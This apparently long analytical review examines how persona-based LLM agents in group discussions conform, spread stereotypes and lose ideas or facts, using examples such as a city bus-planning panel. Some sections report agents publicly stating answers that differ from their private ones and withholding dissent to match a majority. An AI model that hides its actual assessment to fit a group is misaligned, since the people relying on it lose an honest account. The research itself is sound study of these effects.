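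Knowing the other agents' genders also affected the debates. Female Republican agents were more conservative than male ones by 0.32 points on the seven-point scale (p = 0.003), but they moved left when both of the other agents were men. Bandaru and colleagues ran many such comparisons on small samples, so some of the significant results may be due to chance. Mistral's ratings could also reflect the model's own political leanings. The neutral agent's behavior is more relevant to the influence of majorities. When it discussed gun violence with two Democrats, it moved toward their position and ended with a stronger position than it had in the three-way debate.

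### From agreement to ideas

All of these experiments measured agreement, scores or attitudes, and none counted new ideas. In most of them, accepting one position meant rejecting another, because a science question has one correct answer and an agent can't both support and oppose a claim. A brainstorming panel, however, can list both the student's late buses and the engineer's new bus lanes, even if every agent prefers the bus lanes. Unequal influence removes ideas only if the panel has to choose among them, or if agents stop proposing ideas that others ignored.

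If the panel does choose, the voting rule can magnify a small bias. Suppose an idea needs the support of at least three of the other four agents, and each decides independently. With a probability p of support from each agent, the idea survives with probability

P = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

The trust levels for persuasion on GPT-4o give a p of 0.664 for a White persona and 0.775 for a Black one. The same idea would survive 59% of the time if it came from the White persona and 78% if it came from the Black one, so an 11-point gap in trust becomes a 19-point gap in survival. This calculation assumes that agents support an idea as readily as they are persuaded of a claim, which no one has tested. The bias would hardly matter if the panel instead kept every idea that at least one other agent supported, because the chances of survival would then be 98.7% and 99.7%.

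## How discussion spreads a bias or loses a viewpoint

An idea can disappear from a discussion even if no agent distrusts the persona behind it. Suppose the wheelchair-user agent is the only one on the bus panel that wants drivers to wait until every passenger is seated. The agent may never state this opinion, may state it and then side with the others, or may stop writing as a wheelchair user. Even if it keeps defending the opinion, the final summary may leave it out.

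Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024), in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, looked for these losses among GPT-3.5-Turbo agents with national personas. Each agent first privately answered questions from international opinion surveys, and the researchers excluded agents whose answers didn't fit the survey results for their country. Groups of five then debated or collaborated until one agent ended the conversation. A manager agent reported the group's answer, and each agent answered privately again. The model is now several generations old, so the exact rates are mainly of historical interest.

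In one debate, the agents discussed whether the European Union should admit Ukraine within ten years. In private, the Italian agent opposed admission, while the Bulgarian, Slovak, Polish and Spanish agents favored it. In the discussion, the Bulgarian agent argued for admission and the Italian agent argued against it, citing corruption and tension with Russia. The Spanish agent then wrote "As the French agent" and argued in favor, although the French agent was not in this group and had privately been against admission. The summary included the Italian agent's objections, but the group's answer was just "Favor". When asked again in private, the Italian agent also favored admission.

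### Opinions that agents keep to themselves

The first agent to speak in these groups sometimes stated an opinion different from its private one, even though it had seen only the other participants' nationalities. This happened more often in groups with more varied opinions. Other agents contradicted themselves later in the debate. Among lone dissenters who gave the same private answer before and after a debate, an average of 43% of statements during the debate differed from that answer.

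Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, made the same comparison between public and private answers with nine newer models and no personas. They used it to estimate three rates:

- the withholding rate c, which is how often an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway,
- the internalization rate a, which is how often such an agent then gives the majority's answer in private too, and
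- the net correction rate γ, which is how much more often agents that see dissent move to the correct answer than away from it.

In their model, a small minority with the correct answer grows by (1 − c)γ per round through open dissent and shrinks by ca through silence. It therefore survives only if c is below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.2 and a = 0.6, for instance, dissenters would have to withhold their answer less than a quarter of the time. An unusual idea for the buses is probably harder to sustain, because no correct answer draws other agents toward it. If agents that reconsider are as likely to move away from the idea as toward it, γ is 0, so c* is also 0 and any withholding shrinks the minority.

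Telling the models to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. Discussion helped more when the researchers turned off the models' reasoning. Reasoning models often stated their disagreement, but they adopted majority answers more readily and mostly shared evidence for their own choice. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, reasoning removed most of the favoritism toward same-group peers. Reasoning may therefore make a panel fairer to individual personas without helping it keep minority opinions.

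An opinion may be recoverable after an agent has publicly abandoned it. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had yielded to a majority and found that some still represented a premise of their original answer. In the Qwen models, strengthening that representation restored the original answer. The study didn't use personas, and it doesn't claim that the models still believed the answer.

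### Conformity and ordinary second thoughts

It is tempting to blame conformity whenever an agent's answer changes after a discussion. Baltaji and colleagues' own figures suggest that much of the change has another cause:

| Agent's position before the discussion | Changed its private answer after a debate | Changed it after collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| All five agents agree | 29.0% | 15.5% |
| In a majority of four | 46.4% | 29.4% |
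| Lone dissenter | 53.5% | 43.5% |
| All five agents differ | 81.2% | 67.4% |

Many agents changed their answers even when they had all agreed at the start. In debates, lone dissenters changed theirs only 7 percentage points more often than the four agents they disagreed with. After collaboration, the gap was 14 points. Being in the minority therefore mattered, but some agents would probably have changed their answers whatever the others wrote.

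In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five GPT-4o agents without personas answer difficult exam questions. When the agents disagreed, the researchers asked each one again under three separate conditions: alone (the missing control), after seeing the other agents' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases, each pairing one agent with one question.

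| What the agent did | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Changed its answer when asked again alone | 37.0% |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted a peer's after seeing only the answers | 18.5% |
| Kept its answer in both of those conditions, but adopted a peer's after reading the reasoning | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other way | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 32.4% |

Hao and colleagues call the second row strict conformity. It makes up 29.3% of the cases in which the agent kept its answer when alone. Agents changed 46.9% of their answers after seeing their peers' answers, but only 39% of those changes were strict conformity. Without the control, a researcher could easily have attributed all the changes to peer pressure.

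The researchers chose questions on which the agents already disagreed, so the 37% isn't a general rate of instability. The rate also varied between models, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus. Conformity corrected 349 wrong answers and replaced 295 correct ones, so it wasn't always harmful. A brainstorming panel has less to gain from conformity, because an agent that adopts another's idea may leave its own without a supporter.

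Some signs of premature agreement can be detected without a correct answer to compare against. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures for discussions on topics such as city planning, where agents represent different perspectives. One measure, balance, compares the largest narrowing of opinion in a single round with the total narrowing. If the bus panel's disagreement disappeared entirely in the second round, its balance would be close to 0. If it disappeared in four equal steps, its balance would be 0.75. Another measures how unevenly influence is spread among the agents. These measures matched human judgments of debates better than consensus did, but a slow, balanced discussion can still end with every agent making the proposal the model tends to produce.

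### Agents that drop their persona

Other agents also switched nationality, as the Spanish agent did when it adopted a French identity. Baltaji and colleagues found that agents claimed a nationality other than their own in 3.12% of debate messages and 0.26% of collaboration messages. If such messages occurred independently, a debate with ten messages would have a 27% chance of containing at least one. The true rate may be higher, because the search relied on phrases such as "As an X agent" and would have missed an agent that changed perspective without announcing it.

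The switch was usually a reaction to the previous message mentioning a country that no one in the group represented. It was more common in debates, even though agents were instructed to stand firm in them. On the bus panel, a message about parents with strollers might likewise lead the wheelchair-user agent to start writing as a parent.

Some agents also ended up with private answers that no agent had given before, which Baltaji and colleagues call confabulation. Confabulations made up 15.59% of final answers after debates and 8.85% after collaboration. Hao and colleagues' results suggest that some of these agents simply answered differently when asked the same question again.

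### What the final result leaves out

A viewpoint can also lose useful details during discussion. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a yes-or-no position on a moral dilemma or news issue, along with some of the relevant facts. The agents had no social identities. After three rounds, between 22% and 72% of the important facts no longer appeared in any agent's message, depending on the model, topic and communication structure.

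Some of this loss comes from repeated rewriting, but discussion made it much worse. Over three rounds, GPT-4.1 lost 19.2% of the important facts from news stories without interaction and 67.8% when every agent read all the others' messages. The surviving facts were also more abstract. On the bus panel, "the ramp on route 12 jammed three times last month" might become "improve accessibility", which keeps the topic but no longer tells the city's staff what to fix.

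The final majority took the same side as the model's direct answer in 59% to 76% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This fits Bandaru and colleagues' observation that Republican agents drifted toward a nearly neutral persona. A persona prompt that made agents stubborn kept their positions more varied but did little to help them retain the facts, so agents can continue to disagree after losing the reasons for their disagreement.

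Discussion sometimes carried minority views into the result. In Baltaji and colleagues' experiment, the group's answer mostly followed the distribution of private opinions, and groups chose the most popular opinion less often after debates than after collaboration. The first speaker had an outsize influence, but this influence was weaker in groups with more varied opinions. Some groups, especially the most varied ones, reported an answer that no member had given at the start. Baltaji and colleagues count these answers as new contributions but acknowledge that agents sometimes made errors when summarizing, so some may be mistakes.

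### Stereotyped assignments before and after discussion

The pressures that remove an unusual opinion can also spread a common stereotype. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that little is known about whether interaction strengthens or weakens the effects of individual agents' biases. The answer depends heavily on what is being compared.

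In Borah and Mihalcea's experiment, the personas were just a name and a gender. GPT-4 wrote 111 scenarios, such as running a school computer lab, with both stereotypically male and female tasks. Each agent first proposed who should do what without seeing the others' proposals. After two rounds of discussion, it made a final proposal. The bias score is the share of stereotyped assignments minus the share of reversed ones, so a split of 60% stereotyped, 35% neutral and 5% reversed would score 0.55.

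| Model | One call, no agents | Agents before discussion | Agents after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The bias score rose during discussion in every model, though only slightly in two of them. But GPT-4 was most biased when a single call assigned all the tasks, so switching from that call to a group of agents would have reduced its bias, even though the discussion itself increased it.

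In another version, the researchers privately told all the agents to claim the same task, which made the first proposals less stereotyped. The scores then rose from 0.27 to 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.25 to 0.57 for Mistral. Some of this larger rise probably came from agents giving up their assigned goal. GPT-4's published shares for the first proposals in this version add up to 117%, so its increase is unreliable.

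Borah and Mihalcea also tested two remedies on 32 new scenarios. For self-reflection, each agent received a definition of implicit bias, sometimes with examples, then criticized and revised its first proposal. For fine-tuning, they trained the model further on task assignments with explanations of why each was or wasn't biased. Fine-tuning worked better because even the first proposals were less stereotyped. Combining it with self-reflection and examples reduced GPT-3.5's bias score to 0.01. GPT-4, which they couldn't fine-tune, overcorrected after self-reflection and produced more reversed assignments than stereotyped ones. Both remedies target who gets which task, so they may not help a panel produce a wider range of ideas.

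### Measuring how a stereotype appears and spreads

Comparing scores before and after discussion doesn't show whether the discussion introduced a stereotype or spread one that an agent already had. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these cases. In its experiments, groups of four agents were given questions with too little information to answer, so the correct choice was always "Unknown".

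For example, a young man and an older woman both miss the bus, and the question is who couldn't use the app. In one conversation, one agent starts by choosing the woman, and two others switch to her in the first round. In a second conversation, all four start with "Unknown", and one chooses the woman in the first round. If both conversations end there, the measures are as follows:

| Measure | Definition | Example |
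|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Share of conversations in which a stereotyped answer first appears in that round | 1 of 2, or 50% |
| Propagation | Share of agents that switch to a stereotyped answer already in the conversation, out of those that could | 2 of 3, or 67%, in the first conversation |
| Amplification | Stereotyped answers in that round divided by stereotyped answers at the start | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 in the first conversation |
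| Robustness | Share of conversations that end with no stereotyped answer from any agent | 0 of 2, or 0% |

Amplification is undefined for the second conversation because it would require dividing by zero. It can also be high when stereotypes are rare. GPT-4o mini had its strongest amplification in cooperative discussions and debates, which were more robust overall than competitive ones. New stereotypes appeared and spread mostly in the first round.

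In this experiment, Nguyen and colleagues compared agents that represented social groups with agents that had no group. The table shows robustness for GPT-4.1 mini on BBQ, a standard set of questions about stereotypes.

| Agents represent | Single agent | Cooperative group | Debate | Competitive group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No social group | 93.1% | 93.1% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
| Groups not in the question | 91.7% | 90.4% | 88.0% | 71.8% |
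| The groups in the question | 86.4% | 84.3% | 77.6% | 26.7% |

Personas lowered robustness even without discussion, and competition made this effect far larger. However, the competitive prompt instructed agents to advocate for their group's answer, and any choice other than "Unknown" counted as stereotyped. An agent would therefore score as biased just for siding with its own group.

The single-agent column is also an easier test if it scores one answer at a time, because a group fails if any of its four answers is stereotyped. Four independent agents that each passed 86.4% of the time would all pass in 56% of conversations. Compared with that figure, the cooperative groups and debates did well, and only the competitive groups did badly.

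Smaller models became less robust in cooperative discussion even without personas. Llama-3.1-8B's robustness fell by 6.4 points when agents had no social group and by 9.3 when they represented the groups in the question. Qwen-2.5-7B's fell by 8.4 and 5.1 points, respectively. Discussion can therefore spread stereotypes without personas, and adding personas doesn't consistently make the spread worse.

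### Reputations that form by chance

Guo and Xu (2025), in *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced*, used no personas in their main experiment. Agents known only by number received random jobs, such as data scientist or janitor, and succeeded 80% of the time whatever the job. They saw each other's results, talked, and then assessed which jobs suited each agent. Within a single run, particular agents became strongly associated with particular jobs, with scores of 0.8 to 1.0, although every agent was about equally associated with every job when averaged over all runs.

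An agent that happened to get several technical jobs could become known as a technical agent. A boss agent that assigned jobs based on past results could then strengthen this association by giving the agent more of the same work. An index of these associations averaged about 0.9 when the boss assigned the jobs, compared with 0.7 under random assignment.

These reputations may not be stereotypes, because they describe individual agents rather than groups and may be partly accurate summaries of a short record. Even if an agent's four jobs were drawn at random from four categories, its most common category would make up 53% of its record on average. A model that evaluated the logs found stereotypes in 99% to 100% of runs, but that figure is hard to interpret because there was no condition in which it should have found none.

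Guo and Xu also ran a version with names, ages, genders and descriptions of appearance. In this version, the associations persisted in the average across runs, which makes it more relevant to persona bias. Andrew He, a 28-year-old man with glasses, scored 0.52 for data scientist. But not every result followed a familiar stereotype: Esperanza Morales, a 32-year-old woman with long dark hair, scored only 0.06 for janitor.

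If the same thing happened on the bus panel, the other agents might start to treat the first agent to raise fares as the one to discuss them. That could narrow that agent's later contributions, even if its profile had nothing to do with money.

### When a small bias locks in

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, 2026) offers an explanation for why discussion only sometimes amplifies a bias. It adapts a physics model of magnets, in which each atom tends to align with its neighbors while heat disturbs the alignment. The agents in a debate correspond to the atoms, and the sampling temperature corresponds to the heat.

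Suppose each agent has to choose between more frequent buses and a night service. Let m be the share that chooses more frequent buses minus the share that chooses the night service. For a large group of identical agents, the model predicts

m(next round) = tanh[(λz·m + h) / T]

Here λ is the agents' conformity, z is the number of other agents whose answers each one sees, h is their own slight preference for more frequent buses, and T is the temperature. Tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. Randomness mostly keeps a small bias small when λz/T is below about 1, but above 1 each round reinforces the bias from the last.

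The next table applies the equation to agents with a slight preference (h/T = 0.05) and shows the share that chooses more frequent buses.

| Round | Weak conformity (λz/T = 0.5) | Strong conformity (λz/T = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, before seeing other answers | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 53.7% | 57.4% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 54.7% | 80.8% |
| 5 | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| 7 | 54.9% | 98.0% |

In the second group, the night service almost disappears, although nearly half the agents preferred it at first. A group of five would behave less predictably because a single agent's random choice can decide the outcome. The sharp threshold therefore becomes a gradual transition in small groups.

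Okawa tested these predictions on 11 models. In one task the agents chose between the symbols O and I, and in another they assigned sets of tasks from Borah and Mihalcea's scenarios to people such as Jane and John. At low temperatures, even a slight preference could grow into near-unanimity within a few rounds. Higher temperatures prevented this, and showing each agent fewer of the others' answers weakened the consensus. The pattern was similar when agents recommended investments or judged other models' answers.

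A low temperature also makes identical agents agree without discussion, because each one almost always picks its most probable answer. The growth in agreement from round to round is therefore better evidence of conformity than the final level of agreement. The models also differed in how much they conformed. On the task with names, the estimated conformity of the GPT models was negative, which in this equation means they tended to move away from the majority.

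Mixing different agents reduced the lock-in. As the strength of the agents' bias varied in both directions, the final m ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 in groups of three identical models and from −0.5 to 0.2 in groups that combined GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek. Mixing agents with different temperatures also reduced bias and improved performance on the investment and judging tasks.

The equations also allow for a mix of personas, but none of the agents in these experiments had a social identity or an expert role. Giving a single model different personas would help only if they changed the agents' conformity or preferences enough. If the nurse, student and engineer agents all lean slightly toward more frequent buses, the panel can still get stuck on that idea.

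## Ideas from personas working separately

To see how personas affect ideas before any discussion, researchers have compared ideas from personas that worked alone. In most of these experiments, a varied set of personas widened the range of ideas, even though individual personas tended to repeat themselves.

### Writers who all had the same AI help

The best-known evidence that AI help makes people's work more alike comes from Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence adventure story set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone, a second could request a three-sentence plot from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five plots. GPT-4 wrote every plot on a given topic from the same one-line prompt.

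Readers who didn't know which writers had help rated the stories 5.4% more novel when the writer could request one plot and 8.1% more novel when the writer could request five. But the stories were more alike. Doshi and Hauser measured each story's cosine similarity, on a scale of 0 to 100, to the average of the other stories in its group. Access to one plot raised this similarity by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72.

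Wan and Kalman, who extended this experiment, describe the increases in similarity as 10.7% and 8.9%, but those figures are shares of the 8.1-point range among the stories people wrote alone. The average similarity was about 90, so the increases were statistically clear but amounted to only about 1%.

Wan and Kalman blamed the shared prompt.

### Ten personas and 300 plots

To vary the prompts, Wan and Kalman had OpenAI's o1-preview model list 14 kinds of trait, such as cultural background, favorite genre and attitude to technology, and combine them into ten profiles. GPT-4o then wrote 30 plots as each persona, all about an adventure on another planet. The instructions ruled out plots that resembled earlier ones, mentioned the persona's traits or gave those traits to the main character.

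| Plots compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same persona | 87.41 |
| From different personas | 82.93 |
| From 30 runs of Doshi and Hauser's prompt | 90.99 |

The first two figures are a fair comparison. The published significance test overstates the certainty, because it treats 44,850 pairs of plots as independent when each plot appears in 299 of them. But for all ten personas, plots by the same persona were more similar to one another than to the other personas' plots, which is unlikely to be chance. For seven of the ten, the highest similarity between two plots by the same persona was 100.00, so the researchers' checks apparently missed a few duplicates.

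The figure for the plain prompt is harder to interpret because those plots came from GPT-4, not GPT-4o, and from 30 separate runs in which the model couldn't see its earlier plots. Separate runs can make ideas much less varied even when the persona stays the same. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o invent products for college students. The average cosine distance between ideas was 0.679 when the model wrote 100 ideas per session and 0.452 when it wrote each idea in a new session.

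The 90.99 is therefore best compared with the 82.93, since both come from plots written in different sessions. Testing whether a persona makes a single session more repetitive would require 30 plots that GPT-4o wrote in one session without a persona, which Wan and Kalman didn't collect.

Repetition within each persona has little effect on a large pool. If n personas contribute m ideas each, the share of pairs in which both ideas come from the same persona is

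(m − 1) / (nm − 1)

With ten personas and 30 plots each, 29/299 of the pairs, or about 10%, come from the same persona. The average similarity across all 300 plots is therefore 83.4, close to the figure for different personas. If each of the five agents on the bus panel wrote ten ideas, 18% of the pairs would come from the same agent. Personas could then make each agent's list more repetitive and still make the combined pool more varied. The pool's average similarity would rise only if the increase in similarity within lists were more than 4.4 times the decrease between lists.

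### Whether mainstream personas wrote mainstream plots

Wan and Kalman also scored how distinctive each persona was by subtracting its similarity to the other personas from its similarity to itself. The table shows the two highest and two lowest scores.

| Persona | Similarity to own plots | Similarity to others' plots | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos (Caribbean, loves comedy) | 87.42 | 79.73 | 7.69 |
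| Thomas (Indigenous, likes dystopian fiction) | 90.11 | 83.06 | 7.05 |
| Kenji (East Asian, likes mysteries) | 87.74 | 84.59 | 3.15 |
| Elena (North American, likes graphic novels) | 85.17 | 82.69 | 2.48 |

The scores at the two extremes seem to fit the filter claim. Elena sees herself as an entrepreneur, and Wan and Kalman suggest that her background may match common patterns in the training data, which would pull her plots toward the average. In one of her plots, an astronaut races to decipher alien technology on a collapsing planet. Carlos's plots include a crash landing on a planet made of jelly, with living gummy bears.

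But the other columns don't support this reading. If Elena's plots were the most mainstream, they should have been the most similar to everyone else's. They ranked seventh out of ten in similarity, slightly below the average, and Kenji's ranked first. Elena's distinctiveness was low because her own plots differed so much from one another. By this measure, the North American persona had the widest range.

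The profiles also differ in too many ways to attribute any result to culture. Amina, a Middle Eastern persona, is also an entrepreneur. The two European personas have different tastes. Liam likes science fiction and Isabella likes romance, and their plots scored 83.96 and 81.86 respectively for similarity to the other personas' plots. Carlos's profile describes him as a joker, which would probably have set his plots apart wherever he came from, and the embeddings may reflect his comic tone as much as his ideas. Changing only "Caribbean" to "North American" in his profile would have isolated the effect of culture.

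A distinctive voice can also be a stereotype. Thomas's plots were almost as repetitive as those from the plain prompt. In one of the two published examples, a nomadic tribe that has lived in harmony with nature for centuries defends its sacred stones against a mining corporation. In the other, an astronaut finds a peaceful civilization devoted to community and the environment. Thomas's profile mentions hiking and community leadership, but the sacred stones and ancestral wisdom more likely came from the word "indigenous". Some stereotypes may have entered earlier, when o1-preview wrote the profiles. The traits were supposed to be random, but the model made the East Asian persona indirect and fond of harmony and the South Asian one a traditional scholar.

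Thomas's plots therefore widened the pool, even though they were narrow and probably stereotyped. A diversity score would reward a designer for including him.

### Stories people wrote from the persona plots

In the second phase, Wan and Kalman asked 100 people in the UK to write a story about another planet. They dropped three who had used outside AI, which left 32 writers with no AI help, 33 who could request one plot and 32 who could request up to five. The plots came at random from the pool of 300.

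Average similarity by Doshi and Hauser's measure was 90.59 without help, 90.10 with one plot and 90.23 with up to five. None of the differences was significant. In a second analysis, which modeled every pair of stories, access to one plot lowered similarity by 1.07 points (p = 0.019), while the decrease with up to five was not significant. A more conservative test, which used a single average for each story, showed no significant difference among the three groups (p = 0.103).

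The sample was small. Wan and Kalman estimate that their experiment had a 55% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed, and that they would have needed about 165 writers for an 80% chance. The evidence that persona plots made stories more varied than unaided ones is therefore weak.

There is better evidence that the personas' ideas didn't make stories more alike. The published figures imply rough 95% intervals for the change in similarity of −1.4 to 0.5 points with one plot and −1.3 to 0.6 points with five. Both intervals exclude the increases that Doshi and Hauser found.

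However, the personas may not be the only cause of the difference, because the two experiments used different models and topics, and no group in the new experiment received plots from a plain prompt. Nobody rated the new stories, so it's unknown whether they kept the gains in novelty.

### Why one persona narrows a session and many widen the pool

Deng and colleagues explain these effects with two ideas from the psychology of creativity. The first is knowledge partitioning. Each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, so people start from different places. If asked for a fitness product, a birdwatcher might suggest a hiking app that follows seasonal migrations, while a software engineer who prefers sitting down might turn workouts into a game. A language model learns from text by millions of people, but training merges their knowledge into one distribution. Later training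 on people's pooled preferences narrows that distribution further, so each new session starts from the same place.

The second idea is fixation, the tendency of early ideas to constrain later ones. People who have seen an example often borrow from it without noticing, even after someone tells them not to. Models do something similar because they generate each idea from a prompt that contains the previous ones. In the notation used earlier for persona s and question q, a session draws its first idea from p(y | s, q) and its k-th idea from

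p(y | s, q, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Changing s gives sessions different starting points. But s also stays in the prompt for every later idea, so it can keep a session near where it started. On the bus panel, the agent with the student persona might propose a cheap night pass that no other agent would have suggested, then nine more ideas about student discounts.

The first experiment tested these predictions with GPT-4o. The model proposed ten fitness products, one at a time, in each of 99 sessions per condition. For comparison, 99 people did the same task. The "creative" personas were fitness entrepreneurs and investors, such as the founder of Lululemon. The "ordinary" personas were drawn at random from 200,000 Persona Hub profiles and included a retired politician, a dairy farmer and an ink chemist.

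The table also includes a second experiment, which added chain-of-thought prompting. The model first listed ten short titles, then made them bolder and more different from each other, then wrote the full ideas. The first column of results counts the distinct combinations of goal, need and product form in each condition's 990 ideas. The next shows how much the starting points of ten sessions differ. The last shows how quickly a session finds new categories, and a lower number means more fixation.

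| Condition | Combinations | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 208 | 14.29 | 1.020 |
| No persona | 89 | 8.71 | 1.023 |
| Creative personas | 164 | 12.32 | 0.985 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 14.05 | 0.875 |
| No persona, chain of thought | 162 | 9.28 | 1.354 |
| Ordinary personas, chain of thought | 264 | – | 1.067 |

Without personas, the model was no more fixated than people were, but its ideas as a whole were less diverse than people's because its sessions all started in similar places. Ordinary personas almost entirely removed this difference, and the model matched people's total of 208 combinations. However, each session with personas added categories about 14% more slowly, or roughly one fewer category over ten ideas.

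Creative personas did less to separate the sessions. Deng and colleagues suggest that famous founders often appear together in text, so their names lead the model to similar ideas. A simpler explanation is that nearly all of these founders are known for work in or around one industry. Either way, how creative a persona is seems to matter less than how much it differs from the others.

### Asking for more different ideas

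Chain-of-thought prompting mainly reduced fixation, while personas mainly changed the starting points. This probably explains why using both worked best, producing 264 combinations compared with people's 208. People who followed a similar procedure didn't improve. In samples of 83, they produced 184 combinations with the procedure and 196 without it.

However, the model wrote all ten ideas at once in the chain-of-thought sessions and one by one in the others. To check how much this mattered, Deng and colleagues had the model revise lists whose ideas it had written one by one. The figures below are for 83 sessions per condition.

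| | Ideas one at a time | Same ideas, then revised | All ten planned and revised together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 85 | 103 | 152 |
| Ordinary personas | 190 | 203 | 240 |

Revision alone produced only about a quarter of the gain in combinations. With personas, it didn't significantly reduce fixation either (p = 0.178). Most of the benefit therefore seems to depend on planning the whole list before the model writes any idea in full. Adding "make these more different" to the end of a persona's session is likely to help less than planning would.

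Deng and colleagues didn't measure whether the products were useful or feasible, and an instruction to be bolder could easily make some of them less so.

### What changed with newer models

Deng and colleagues repeated both experiments with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each cell gives the Gemini result first and the GPT result second.

| Condition | Combinations | Categories in ten first ideas | New categories per idea |
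|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 63 / 68 | 9.14 / 4.22 | 0.895 / 0.992 |
| Creative personas | 196 / 172 | 14.11 / 12.99 | 0.641 / 0.815 |
| Ordinary personas | 215 / 198 | 14.11 / 13.05 | 0.680 / 0.816 |
| No persona, chain of thought | 135 / 144 | 7.11 / 8.25 | 1.204 / 1.410 |
| Ordinary personas, chain of thought | 274 / 263 | 15.03 / 15.10 | 0.995 / 1.215 |

The overall pattern held, but sessions without personas became less diverse as a group. Ten identical first ideas would cover three categories, so GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 4.22 means that nearly every session started with the same kind of product. Personas raised the score to about 13, so they are more useful with this model than with GPT-4o, at least for making sessions start with different ideas.

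Personas also narrowed individual sessions more in the newer models. Compared with no persona, ordinary personas slowed the discovery of new categories by 18% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 24% with Gemini. Creative personas, which had barely affected fixation in GPT-4o, increased it in the newer models about as much as ordinary personas did. One possible reason is that newer models follow persona instructions more closely.

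The advantage of ordinary over creative personas shrank too. The two groups' first ideas were about equally diverse with both newer models, and the gap in combinations fell from 44 with GPT-4o to 19 with Gemini and 26 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Creative personas scored slightly higher on average distance between ideas. The choice of personas still matters, but a rule for choosing them may not carry over from one model to another.

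### When the personas are too similar

Terwiesch and colleagues come closest to comparing a skewed set of personas with a varied set and with no personas. They asked GPT-4o for physical products that college students could buy for less than about $50. In the main test, GPT-4o wrote 100 ideas in each of 20 sessions, with a different student persona each time, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. The researchers then drew 100 of the 2,000 ideas at random.

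The average cosine distance was 0.757 with these personas and 0.679 without them. For ideas from real students, it was 0.773. Putting a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt raised the distance only to 0.686, so the personas' effect didn't come merely from adding varied text.

The researchers then tried four other sets of personas. The table shows how much more alike the personas' ideas were than real students' ideas, so lower numbers mean more diversity.

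| Personas | Similarity above real students' ideas |
|---|---|
| Near-identical first-year business students | 0.088 |
| Wealthy professionals, such as hedge fund managers | 0.048 |
| Students with varied backgrounds | 0.029 |
| Unusual people, such as a falconer | 0.037 |
| Outlandish characters, such as a sentient cloud | 0.055 |

Without personas, the corresponding gap was about 0.094. The near-identical business-student personas were hardly better than no personas, while varied student personas removed most of the gap. More unusual personas didn't help further. They moved the ideas away from those of real students, but the ideas still clustered together.

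But random personas don't always widen the range of ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalyzed data from an earlier experiment by Boussioux and colleagues, in which GPT-4 proposed business ideas for reusing materials and reducing waste. Prompts with random personas produced more similar ideas than prompts without personas in all four comparisons. In one, average similarity was 0.560 with personas and 0.465 without. The reason for this is unclear.

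### What this means for the filter claim

The business students' ideas were at least as diverse as those from a model without personas, and the fitness entrepreneurs' ideas were much more diverse. Both groups gained less diversity than a more varied set of personas did, and the business students gained almost none. A developer who replaces a default model with a skewed panel may therefore see diversity rise without noticing that a better choice of personas would have raised it further.

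An application that uses only one persona narrows the ideas within each session and offers none of the variety between personas. If thousands of people use the same assistant with the same profile, their ideas could converge, much as the stories did in Doshi and Hauser's experiment.

None of these experiments measured whether the output included the actual views of underrepresented groups. Wan and Kalman didn't compare Thomas's plots with stories by Indigenous writers. One of Deng and colleagues' ordinary personas is a person with multiple sclerosis who shares coping strategies online. That persona's ideas count toward diversity even if they reflect only what the model associates with the disease rather than what people with it want. The categories wouldn't show this, because they don't record whether someone with limited mobility could use a product.

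## Ideas from personas in discussion

Personas that work alone usually widen the range of ideas. In a discussion, the range also depends on who speaks first, who has authority and who writes the final text. Chen and colleagues tested these influences with more than 10,000 research proposals.

In their main experiment, three agents based on DeepSeek-V3 discussed a topic in AI research, such as robotics or causal reasoning, for four rounds. In a fifth round, one of them wrote a single proposal. The researchers ran 50 sessions on each of 20 topics, so each setting produced 1,000 proposals. The diversity scores compare proposals from separate sessions, as if the city ran its bus panel 50 times and kept one plan each time. They don't measure how many ideas one panel can list.

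### Five kinds of team

The table shows Vendi scores for all 1,000 proposals together and the average score within a topic. DeepSeek-V3 also graded 60 proposals from each team on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Team | Vendi, all topics | Vendi, within a topic | Quality | Novelty | Workability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three first-year doctoral students | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| A leader and two collaborators | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
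| A senior, a mid-career researcher and a student | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| Three senior researchers without distinct roles | 5.57 | 1.66 or 3.09 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Experts in AI, biology and medicine | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

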